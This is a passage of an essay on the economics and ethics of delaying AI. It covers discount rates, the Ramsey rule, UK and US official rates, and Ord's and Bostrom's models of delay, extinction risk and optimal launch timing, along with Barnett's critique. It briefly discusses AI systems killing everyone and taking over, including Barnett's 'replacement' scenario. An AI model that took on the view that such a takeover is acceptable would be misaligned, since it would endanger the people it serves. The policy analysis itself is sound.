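Catch-up also lowers the cost of delaying a growing stream. Running a year behind costs gb/(r − g) if the gap stays at the same percentage forever. If that percentage shrinks at a rate c, the cost falls to gb/(r − g + c). With growth of 2 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and c at 10 percent, it drops from 2 trillion dollars to 0.18 trillion. The total cost of a year's delay then falls from 3 trillion to about 1.2 trillion. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the total is also about 1.2 trillion, whereas without catch-up it has no limit. Most of the cost of delaying a growing stream at low discount rates therefore comes from assuming that the percentage gap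 never shrinks.

### One trillion dollars a year at three discount rates

The table gives the cost of delay, in trillions of dollars, when first-year benefits are $1 trillion. The first three rows are for a one-year delay and use the exact factor 1 − e^(−r).

| Pattern | Formula | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat endless stream, one year late | (1 − e^(−r))b/r | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
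| Twenty-year stream moved whole, one year late | (1 − e^(−r))(1 − e^(−20r))b/r | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Stream growing 2 percent a year, one year late | (1 − e^(−r))b/(r − g) | Unbounded | 2.96 | 1.35 |
| Whole flat stream forgone | b/r | 50 | 33 | 14 |

At 3 percent, the costs range from $0.44 trillion to $33 trillion, a factor of 75, although all four streams bring the same benefits in their first year. An estimate of AI's benefits in a single year is therefore of very little use in working out the cost of delaying or losing them.

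A higher discount rate makes each year of delay remove a larger fraction of the benefits' present value, but it also makes that present value smaller. It therefore raises some of these losses and lowers others. For a constant, endless stream of benefits, the two effects nearly cancel.

Because the twenty-year stream has no distant benefits, raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent cuts its value by only about a third, from 16.5 trillion dollars to 10.8 trillion. The share of that value lost to a year's delay more than triples, so the cost of delay rises. The growing stream gets most of its value from later years, so a higher rate reduces its value much more. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent cuts it from 100 trillion dollars to 20 trillion, while the share lost to a year's delay a little more than doubles, so the cost of delay falls. If people lose the stream altogether, they lose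 its full value, which is smaller at a higher rate.

A low discount rate therefore makes delay expensive only if the benefits keep growing. It doesn't if they last a fixed time, and if they are flat, the rate makes almost no difference. Which rate to use is a separate problem, but there is little point in arguing about it before settling which pattern the benefits follow.

Published costs are often percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing the period they cover. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a policy that puts safety research first and leaves customers with no service for the first 30 months. Over two years, the policy costs customers 100 percent of the service's value, but over five years it costs them only 13 percent. The percentage falls so far because service improves quickly enough that, without the policy, five years of it would be worth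 13.65 times as much as two.

The absolute loss is larger over five years, at about 1.8 times the entire two-year value, because the longer period also includes the six months without service after the second year. The 13 percent figure covers five years and the 100 percent figure covers two, so anyone who quotes either should state the period.

### Counting one loss twice

A short calculation shows why "a year behind" and "permanently a few percent poorer" are the same path when benefits keep growing. If benefits grow at a rate g and arrive T years late, they are b × e^(g(t − T)) at time t. Separating the exponent gives

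b × e^(g(t − T)) = e^(−gT) × b × e^(gt).

The left side is the baseline moved T years later, and the right side is the baseline multiplied by a fixed fraction. With 2 percent growth and a one-year delay, the fraction is 0.98. Ord makes the same point about speeding progress up. On an exponential path, bringing progress forward in time has the same effect as an "enhancement", his word for multiplying the value of every future moment by the same amount.

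Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, supposes that science stops for a year. After a lag, income growth slows for one year and then returns to its usual rate, but income stays about 0.25 percent below the baseline in every later year. If income normally grows by 2 percent a year, 0.25 percent is about six weeks of growth, so the permanent loss is equivalent to a six-week delay. This delay is much shorter than the pause because Clancy assumes that some growth continues without science.

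Suppose a critic of an AI pause prices the growing stream at a discount rate of 3 percent and finds that a year's delay costs 2.96 trillion dollars. She then correctly notes that people will be about 2 percent worse off in every later year than they would have been without the delay, values this loss at 1.96 trillion, and adds it on. Her total of 4.9 trillion is about two thirds too high because it counts the later losses twice. The original 2.96 trillion already included 1.00 trillion for the year with no benefits and 1.96 trillion for running a year behind afterwards.

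The mistake is even larger if she works with a country's total income instead of the extra income from AI. Suppose an economy with an income of 10 trillion dollars stands still for a year and then resumes growing at 2 percent. People keep the income they already have, so the first-year term drops out and the whole cost is the present value of the growth they miss, about 20 trillion dollars at a 3 percent discount rate. Being a year behind and being 2 percent poorer are two descriptions of this same loss, so adding them gives exactly double the true figure.

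A pause can cause both a postponement and a lasting loss. Multiplying the length of the delay by the growth rate shows how much of a claimed loss is postponement. If growth is 2 percent and someone predicts that a one-year delay will leave benefits permanently 5 percent below the baseline, postponement accounts for about 2 of the 5 points. The other 3 would need another cause, such as researchers leaving the field permanently. If that cause is real, those 3 points add about 3 trillion dollars to the critic's original 2.96 trillion.

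## Choosing the discount rate, and what decides the answer when it is zero

Governments usually discount future benefits by 2 to 7 percent a year, while most moral philosophers would use a rate of zero. They disagree less than these figures suggest, because governments mostly discount money, whereas the philosophers' zero rate applies to welfare.

Rising incomes are a reason to discount future money, because an extra dollar does less good for richer people. This doesn't apply to a year free of pain, which is probably worth about as much to someone rich in 2060 as to someone poorer today.

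### The Ramsey rule

Economists often work out the discount rate on money with the *Ramsey rule*:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

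If η is 1 and incomes grow by 2 percent a year, an extra dollar does about 2 percent less good each year than it did the year before, which is why the rule multiplies η by g. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put ρ at 0.5 percent and think η most likely lies between 1 and 1.5.

If ρ is 0.5 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a discount rate of 2.5 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 10.5 percent. A hundred dollars due in ten years is worth 78 dollars today in the slower economy and 35 dollars in the faster one. People in the faster economy will be 2.7 times as rich in ten years as they are now, so the money will benefit them much less than it would today.

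### Faster growth and a larger stream

It is tempting to conclude that if AI makes growth very fast, delaying it costs little, because future dollars will count for so little. But fast growth also means that there will be more of those dollars. If AI's benefits grow as fast as incomes, their present value is b/(r − g), and the Ramsey rule gives

r − g = ρ + (η − 1)g.

When η is 1, the stream is worth b/ρ however fast the economy grows. A year's delay removes a share of about r from that value, and r is larger when growth is faster, so faster growth makes the delay cost more. The table shows this for benefits that start at 1 trillion dollars a year, with ρ at 0.5 percent.

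| η | Growth | Discount rate | Present value | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 2.5 percent | $200 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 1 | 10 percent | 10.5 percent | $200 trillion | $19.9 trillion |
| 1.25 | 2 percent | 3 percent | $100 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| 1.25 | 10 percent | 13 percent | $33 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| 2 | 2 percent | 4.5 percent | $40 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
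| 2 | 10 percent | 20.5 percent | $9.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent makes the delay four times as expensive when η is 1 and leaves the cost almost unchanged when η is 2. It doesn't make the delay cheaper in any of these cases. The largest figure, 19.9 trillion dollars, depends on growth of 10 percent continuing forever, which is hard to believe. If that growth lasted 50 years and then stopped, the figure would fall to about 5 trillion.

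The discount rate and the forecast of benefits have to assume the same growth. A standard rate of 3 percent assumes that incomes grow by 1 or 2 percent a year. If it is applied to AI benefits growing at 10 percent a year, their value comes out infinite, but only because the growth assumptions don't match. A milder version of this mistake is already common. Freeman and Groom found that some UK departments forecast benefits using growth rates that differ from the 2 percent built into the official discount rate.

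The Ramsey rule also assumes that the project being evaluated won't change how incomes grow, which is reasonable for a new bridge but not for a technology that might multiply growth by five. For projects large enough to affect growth, Freeman and Groom recommend "explicit welfare analysis", which means estimating how well off people would be with and without the project and comparing the two.

If AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent but arrives a year late, incomes stay about 8 percent below what they would have been for as long as the fast growth lasts. The shortfall in dollars grows tenfold every 23 years, but if η is 1, the welfare loss is the same every year, because losing 8 percent of income hurts someone who earns 900,000 dollars as much as someone who earns 90,000. The analyst then discounts this yearly loss by ρ alone. If ρ is 0.5 percent, the total discounted loss over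 an endless future is 200 times the loss in a single year.

### Official rates in 2026

The United States has changed its official discount rate twice in three years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on judging the costs and benefits of regulations, told agencies to use both 3 percent, for effects on consumption, and 7 percent, for effects on investment. The Biden administration lowered the rate to 2 percent in November 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn, and according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version.

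In the United Kingdom, the Treasury's *Green Book* sets the discount rate for public projects. Until this autumn it was 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (with η at 1) and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. For years 31 to 75 the rate was 3 percent, and after that it was 2.5 percent. In November the University of York (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, had used the Budget to confirm a new headline rate of 3 percent.

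| Guidance | In use | Standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Circular A-4, 2003 version | Until 2024, and again since February 2025 | 3 and 7 percent |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 version | March 2024 to February 2025 | 2 percent |
| UK Green Book, old rate | Until autumn 2026 | 3.5 percent (1.5 percent for health) |
| UK Green Book, new rate | Announced in autumn 2026 | 3 percent |

The American reversal barely changes the estimated loss from delaying a flat stream of benefits by a year. But it lowers the estimated loss from never receiving the stream by a third if the agency uses a 3 percent discount rate, and by about 70 percent if it uses 7 percent.

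The new British rate follows Freeman and Groom's recommendation. They got 1.875 percent by lowering expected growth to 1.5 percent, raising η to 1.25, and subtracting half a point because a possible severe economic disaster makes safe savings more valuable. After comparing this with bond yields, expert opinion and other countries' practice, they settled on 2 percent, then added 1 percentage point because the payoffs of public projects are uncertain and tend to be lower when the economy does badly. If growth were 10 percent, their formula with the same addition would give 13.5 percent, so the new 3 percent rate is no more suitable than the old one for valuing a delay in very fast growth.

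### Discounting health

Cures for diseases are among the largest benefits people expect from AI, and the old Green Book discounted health at only 1.5 percent. It left out the 2 percent for growth on the grounds that a year of good health doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the separate rate for health, converting health into money each year, and discounting it like everything else. As people get richer, they will pay more for the same year of health, so its price rises over time. If the price rises by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 percent, the net rate is 1.5 percent, as before. With the new 3 percent rate, it would be 1 percent. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, so the lower headline rate alone doesn't determine what happens to the health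 rate.

Discounting health at the rate used for money causes a moderate error with ordinary growth and a very large one with growth of 10 percent a year. If someone discounts lives at 10.5 percent, saving 10,000 people in ten years counts the same as saving 3,500 today. But if the amount people will pay for health rises as fast as their incomes, the monetary value of each life also rises by 10 percent a year, so the net rate is 0.5 percent and the 10,000 count as about 9,500. A critic of a slowdown who discounts future cures at the rate for money therefore understates their own case.

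Freeman and Groom reserve one special rate, 1.5 percent, for projects that pay off most when society is doing badly, such as preparations for a pandemic. A slowdown that prevented an AI catastrophe would belong in this group. The benefits it delayed would be largest if the economy did very well, when an extra dollar matters least. By the same reasoning, an analyst should discount the protection a slowdown provides at a lower rate than the benefits it postpones.

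### Setting pure time preference to zero

Once an analyst measures welfare directly, only the ρ term of the Ramsey rule remains. People are often impatient about their own pleasures, but Ord cites experiments in which they were roughly indifferent to when other people received benefits. He takes this as further support for treating people equally regardless of when they live.

Even at a discount rate of half a percent a year, a life saved in a hundred years counts for only 61 percent of a life saved today, and a life saved in a thousand years for less than 1 percent. All future years at today's level together count for no more than 200 undiscounted years, even if humanity lasts for a million. Anyone who believes that most of what matters lies in the far future therefore has to set ρ at or very close to zero.

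Another common reason for discounting is that humanity might die out, and benefits in 2500 are worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy them. Ord accepts this but keeps the risk separate from the discount rate, so that people's choices can change the risk. This matters a lot for AI, because the main purpose of a slowdown is to change that risk.

At a discount rate of zero, an endless stream of benefits adds up to infinity whether it starts now or a year late, so we can't measure the loss from a delay by comparing the totals. Ord avoids this problem by assuming that humanity's future ends at some point. The loss from a delay then depends on how that future ends.

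### Pricing a delay by its two ends

Ord writes v₀ for the value of humanity's life per year now and v_τ for its value per year at the end. His formulas give the effect of bringing progress forward by a short time δt, and reversing the signs gives the effect of a delay.

A delay adds a period at the beginning, during which people go on living at today's level. That period is worth v₀δt. Afterwards everything happens as it would have, only later. If the end date is fixed, the last stretch of the original future no longer fits in before the end, and people lose about v_τδt. The total loss is

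(v_τ − v₀)δt.

If the end date moves with progress, nothing drops off the end. Humanity has the same future as before plus an extra period at the start, so the delay produces a gain of

v₀δt.

With a discount rate of zero, everything between the start and end of the future cancels out. The result is the same whether progress is steady or comes in bursts. Whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion matters only because a longer future may reach a higher final level. If that final level is ten times as good as the present, a one-year delay loses the equivalent of nine years of life at today's level if the end date is fixed, and gains one such year if the delay also pushes the end date back a year.

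In his essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares progress to an album whose songs keep getting better, assuming that the end date moves when progress speeds up or slows down. Someone who skips an early track reaches the best songs sooner but misses a good song. Delaying progress is like playing an early track twice.

An asteroid strike, a supervolcano or the death of the sun could end humanity, and would come at the same time whatever people had invented by then. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy could also end it, but would probably come earlier if progress were faster. AI could lead to either kind of ending. If every civilization that builds superintelligence dies out soon afterwards, a year's delay gives everyone one more year, even though it makes superintelligence no safer. If humanity instead handles AI well and lasts until the sun makes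 the Earth uninhabitable, the same delay takes away a year of life at its very best.

Catch-up makes the end date much less important. If the world has completely caught up by some date, the value at that date replaces the final value in the formula. For example, if the world catches up when life is twice as good as now, a one-year delay loses one year of life at today's level, however humanity ends.

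### The 10 percent example

Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, but deciding whether to delay may not require much certainty. In a footnote to *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as there is at least a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed.

To derive this threshold, let p be the chance that the end date is fixed, and let the final years be k times as good as the present. A one-year delay then loses (k − 1)v₀ with probability p and gains v₀ with probability 1 − p. The average loss is

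p(k − 1)v₀ − (1 − p)v₀ = (pk − 1)v₀.

This is positive when p is greater than 1/k. With k at 10, the threshold is 10 percent, where a 10 percent chance of losing nine years balances a 90 percent chance of gaining one.

| Final years compared with the present | Chance of a fixed end date above which delay does harm | Average loss from a one-year delay if the chance is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 50 percent | None |
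| 10 times as good | 10 percent | 4 years at today's level |
| 100 times as good | 1 percent | 49 years at today's level |

Ord calls this a promising way to defend progress. It supports people who expect AI to make life vastly better, because on their view even a small chance of a fixed end date makes delay harmful on average.

The calculation leaves out any danger during the extra year. If later technology will protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, a delay leaves them exposed for another year. Ord estimates from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. If the future lasts a million years and is on average ten times as good as the present, an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss equal to 100 years at today's level, far more than the nine years in the earlier example. But a delay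 that also lowered the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000 would cancel out that loss. At a discount rate of zero, very small changes in the chance of extinction can easily outweigh the direct effect of a delay.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for every second we delay settling the galaxies around our own. He still concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would remove only a minute fraction of the time people could spend in them, whereas extinction would remove all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

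If the future lasts a billion years, with a fixed end date and nearly all of it equally good, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its value. Adding one percentage point to the risk of losing that whole future reduces its expected value by a hundredth of the total, which is ten million times as much.

Ord reaches a similar result with a much shorter future. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical species, bringing progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million, which he thinks would be far easier to do. A percentage point of survival is therefore worth about 10,000 years of delay. For one year's delay to matter as much as that percentage point, the final year would have to be about 10,000 times as good as the average one. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds even if the future is far less grand than he pictures, as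 long as it is long and people count all of it.

Delay does cause one small permanent loss, although most of the losses that people describe as permanent are not. The universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away from us, so the later people set out, the fewer galaxies they can ever reach. On a rough estimate, each year of delay loses one ten-billionth of the reachable resources.

If the future could contain 10²³ people, a figure that Bostrom considered conservative, then losing one part in ten billion of it with each year of delay means losing ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the present population. But anyone who counts those lives also has to count the 10²³ that extinction would prevent. By this measure alone, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about 100 million years of delay. With a discount rate of even 0.5 percent, the galaxies lost to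 delay would count for practically nothing, because most of what people might do with them lies so far in the future.

### Whether such remote effects should count

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objects that people would not accept this kind of reasoning about any other subject. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about a policy's effects over the next twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would support a disastrous war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks people are right to reject such arguments, since nobody can predict effects that remote, and argues that AI policy should depend on what happens to people alive now and in the coming decades.

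Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might settle the galaxies themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive today, but in his view intelligent life would still have a future.

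Leaving out the far future greatly shortens the delay that a given reduction in extinction risk can justify. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade. On his figures, a year of delay causes nearly 100 million deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify roughly ten months of delay, compared with Bostrom's ten million years.

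Some commenters on Barnett's essay attacked the idea of replacement. One, Denkenberger, pointed out that the argument works only if a universe run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. With so much at stake, even a tiny difference in value would outweigh everything that happens this century. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, in which case people would gain a brief extension of their control rather than a whole universe. Denkenberger answered that even if the eventual loss of control were 99 percent certain, the 1 percent chance of keeping it would still be astronomically important.

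Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct, but his answer assumes that a delay now would affect that remaining 1 percent, which Barnett doubts. The answer works only if a slowdown would permanently change who controls the future. Toby Tremlett raised a simpler problem for Barnett. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power plants would then stop, and no AI would be left to replace people.

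Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, argued that if the harms of AI are too uncertain to count, Barnett can't take the benefits for granted. He noted that new drugs often take decades to reach patients, and thought approval alone would take at least seven years even if AI could invent the drugs instantly. He also argued that some predictions about the distant future are easier than Barnett allows. For example, an observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming couldn't have foreseen much about the lives of chimpanzees, but might well have guessed that there would be fewer of them.

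Guthmann's demand is fair, and it applies to both sides. People who count the galaxies that a delay puts out of reach should also count the chance of losing all of them, and people who ignore the far future because it is unpredictable should ignore both. The same standard may also rule out Barnett's nearer predictions. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggested that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes, not on how many years pass. If AI makes the economy grow ten times as fast, that limit might shrink from decades to a few years. The billion lives that Barnett expects AI to save over a decade of rapid change would then also be too far ahead to predict.

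Barnett's objection better supports giving remote effects little weight than giving them none. But multiplying a guess by 10²³ doesn't make the guess more reliable, so a very large future helps the case for a slowdown only if there is good reason to think the slowdown would make extinction less likely.

### Slowing only AI

Ord assumes in his formulas that everything moves together, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms. A slowdown in AI holds back one part while the rest carries on. Ord calls this *differential progress* and treats it as a separate question. He thinks it could have larger effects than moving everything at once, because it could change how long humanity lasts. He suggests that if advancing all progress turned out to be bad, people might do better to advance moral and institutional progress and perhaps even to delay technology.

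A simple extension of his model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the final years are ten times as good as the present, and that AI accounts for 3 of those 10 units of value and everything else for 7. If the end date is fixed, delaying AI alone by a year loses the 3 units that AI would have added in the last year, while delaying all progress by a year loses 9. If AI itself causes humanity's end, delaying AI alone postpones that end by a year while everything else keeps improving, so people gain an extra final year worth 7 units. Delaying all progress would gain them 1 unit.

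With these numbers, delaying AI does harm on average only if the chance of a fixed end date is above 70 percent. In general, the threshold is the share of the final value that doesn't depend on AI. This assumes that the two kinds of progress add together. If AI becomes the source of nearly all innovation, there will be little other progress during a delay, so everything else will still be worth about 1 unit at the end, and the threshold will fall back to Ord's 10 percent.

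## Counting the people who die before the benefits arrive

Suppose AI leads to a treatment that stops people from ageing, and a slowdown moves its arrival from 2040 to 2041. Society gets the same benefits a year late, but a man who dies of old age in 2040 never gets the treatment and permanently loses the benefits it would have given him.

Whether the harm of the delay includes his loss depends on whose benefits the analyst counts. Suppose the world's population stays at eight billion with or without the treatment, because people have fewer children once nobody dies of old age, and the treatment makes life longer but no better. On an *impersonal* view, which adds up welfare no matter who enjoys it, the delay does no harm, because eight billion people are alive every year either way and their lives are equally good. On a *person-affecting* view, the delay does enormous harm. About 62 million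 people die in a year, and if each would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, they lose 87 billion years of life, or about 11 years for every person alive. The children born in their place don't make up for this, because they wouldn't exist without the delay.

### An operation instead of Russian roulette

The 1,400-year estimate comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2003 argument would accept a delay of ten million years to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. In the new paper he counts only people who already exist, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, he calls this person-affecting view one possible part of a more plausible mixture of views, and says he wanted to study it separately.

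Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. While the world waits for superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

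(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent. It also depends on counting a year of life in the 35th century as much as one in this century. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of 44 percent. At the 0.5 percent that the British Treasury uses, the limit is 81 percent.

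### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, a share m₀ of people die each year before the launch (1 in 40) and a share m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate λ. If the launch comes after t years, people can expect to live

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−λt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

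p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, p* is 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of research would save about 2 percent of people from an AI catastrophe, but about 2 percent who would otherwise have survived would die during the wait. The table gives the best delays for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent | 95 percent |
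|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

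(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model noticed the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

In this model, a long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly, and if it hardly falls, people may as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. Launching immediately is therefore the model's best option even at a 95 percent risk if safety research makes no progress, which is a good reason not to treat its output as advice.

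Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system, because they can then test the system itself. In one scenario, developers need five more years to build it, and the risk it poses falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls by 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, before progress slows again. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause after those five years is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this model, a slowdown in 2026 comes too early, even if a pause of the same length would be worthwhile later.

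### Why impatience can lengthen or shorten the wait

If AI only makes life longer, someone who discounts the future would be in less of a hurry to launch it. Nearly all the benefit lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks its value, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, keep most of theirs.

If life after the launch is also much better, waiting has a second cost. People spend the delay living as they do now when they could already be living far better, and an impatient person minds that more. Let q be how many times better a year of life is after the launch, and ρ the rate of pure time preference. The risk at which people should launch becomes

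p* = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q)/(m₀ + ρ + λ).

When q is 1, ρ cancels out of the numerator and remains only in the denominator, so a higher ρ lowers p* and people wait longer for a safer launch. When q is very large, a higher ρ adds nearly the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which raises p*, so people launch sooner.

The effect changes direction when q equals 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/λ. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, life after the launch has to be only 1.23 times as good as now for impatience to shorten the wait. If it falls by 1 percent a year, life has to be 3.4 times as good. The results in Bostrom's appendix fit this, with one case on each side of the line when life becomes twice as good:

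| Starting risk | Life after the launch | Best delay at ρ = 1.5 percent | At 3 percent | At 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, falling 10 percent a year | As good as now | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50 percent, falling 10 percent a year | Twice as good | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 80 percent, falling 1 percent a year | As good as now | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
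| 80 percent, falling 1 percent a year | Twice as good | 21.9 years | 27.1 years | 31.4 years |

However good life would become after launch, the acceptable risk has a limit. With ρ at 3 percent and the risk falling by 10 percent a year, that limit, p*, never rises above 34 percent. Once the benefits are large enough, the decision depends only on the chance of living to enjoy them, and safety research still improves that chance.

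### Two death rates that don't match

Bostrom's paper gives two figures for how many people die, one three times the other. He doesn't compare them, so the arithmetic in this check is not his.

In the model, 1 person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day.

The model's annual death rate of 1 in 40 comes from the 40 years that people have left on average. A constant rate produces that average, but it makes a child as likely to die this year as a very old person. In reality, most people now alive will die several decades from now. The model predicts that 22 percent of people now alive will die within ten years, whereas at today's actual death rate about 8 percent would.

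The model therefore makes the first years of waiting look about three times as expensive as they are. Counting 1,400 lost years for each death, a one-year delay costs 35 years of life per person at the model's death rate and 11 years at the real one. Putting the real rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens many of the best delays:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if 1 in 40 die each year | Best delay at today's death rate |
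|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. If 1 percent of them were dying each year by the end of the wait, the best delay would be about 9 years. Both figures are much longer than 8 months. Bostrom's advice to hurry toward superintelligence and pause only at the end depends partly on the same death rate, so it is also weaker than it looks.

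Even 62 million deaths a year is probably too high an estimate of the lives lost to delay in the first years, since it assumes that a launch would stop all deaths at once. Bostrom himself points out that new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world, though he is discussing the AI systems that come just before superintelligence.

### Who gains most from speed

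The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, because they are the least likely to survive a delay. Suppose someone has a 1-in-8 chance of dying each year, and safety research cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, this person should want to launch at any risk up to 54 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects AI to provide. If only length of life matters, she gains nothing from a launch this year and should wait, at least until she starts to age. Her interests therefore conflict with those of the old and the sick, which an average over eight billion people doesn't show.

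Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as some moral philosophers think it should, the best launch date moves earlier. He thinks affection between generations probably doesn't change the best date much, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

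Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living far beyond it adds little. This view greatly weakens the case for speed, because the old gain much less from it and the young have more to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom replies that long life seems unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value staying alive more than younger people imagine, although it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

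### Killing 97 percent for the sake of 3 percent

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* turned this into an objection by imagining an offer to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous, yet in the first calculation it is worth exactly as much as a 97 percent chance that everybody dies. Under the offer, the survivors could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse.

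Bostrom answered that the first calculation is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

Both replies are reasonable, but the first is a large concession. If a policy can raise life expectancy and still be monstrous, then life expectancy can't settle whether to launch. Bostrom's fuller models favor more caution, partly because they allow for *diminishing returns*, where a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth. With moderately diminishing returns, ρ at 3 percent and a life twice as good after the launch, the limit for launching now instead of never is about 61 percent, and the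 commenter would make the same objection to an offer that killed 61 percent of people.

### The people left out

The strongest criticism concerned future generations. In the comments, Oliver Habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

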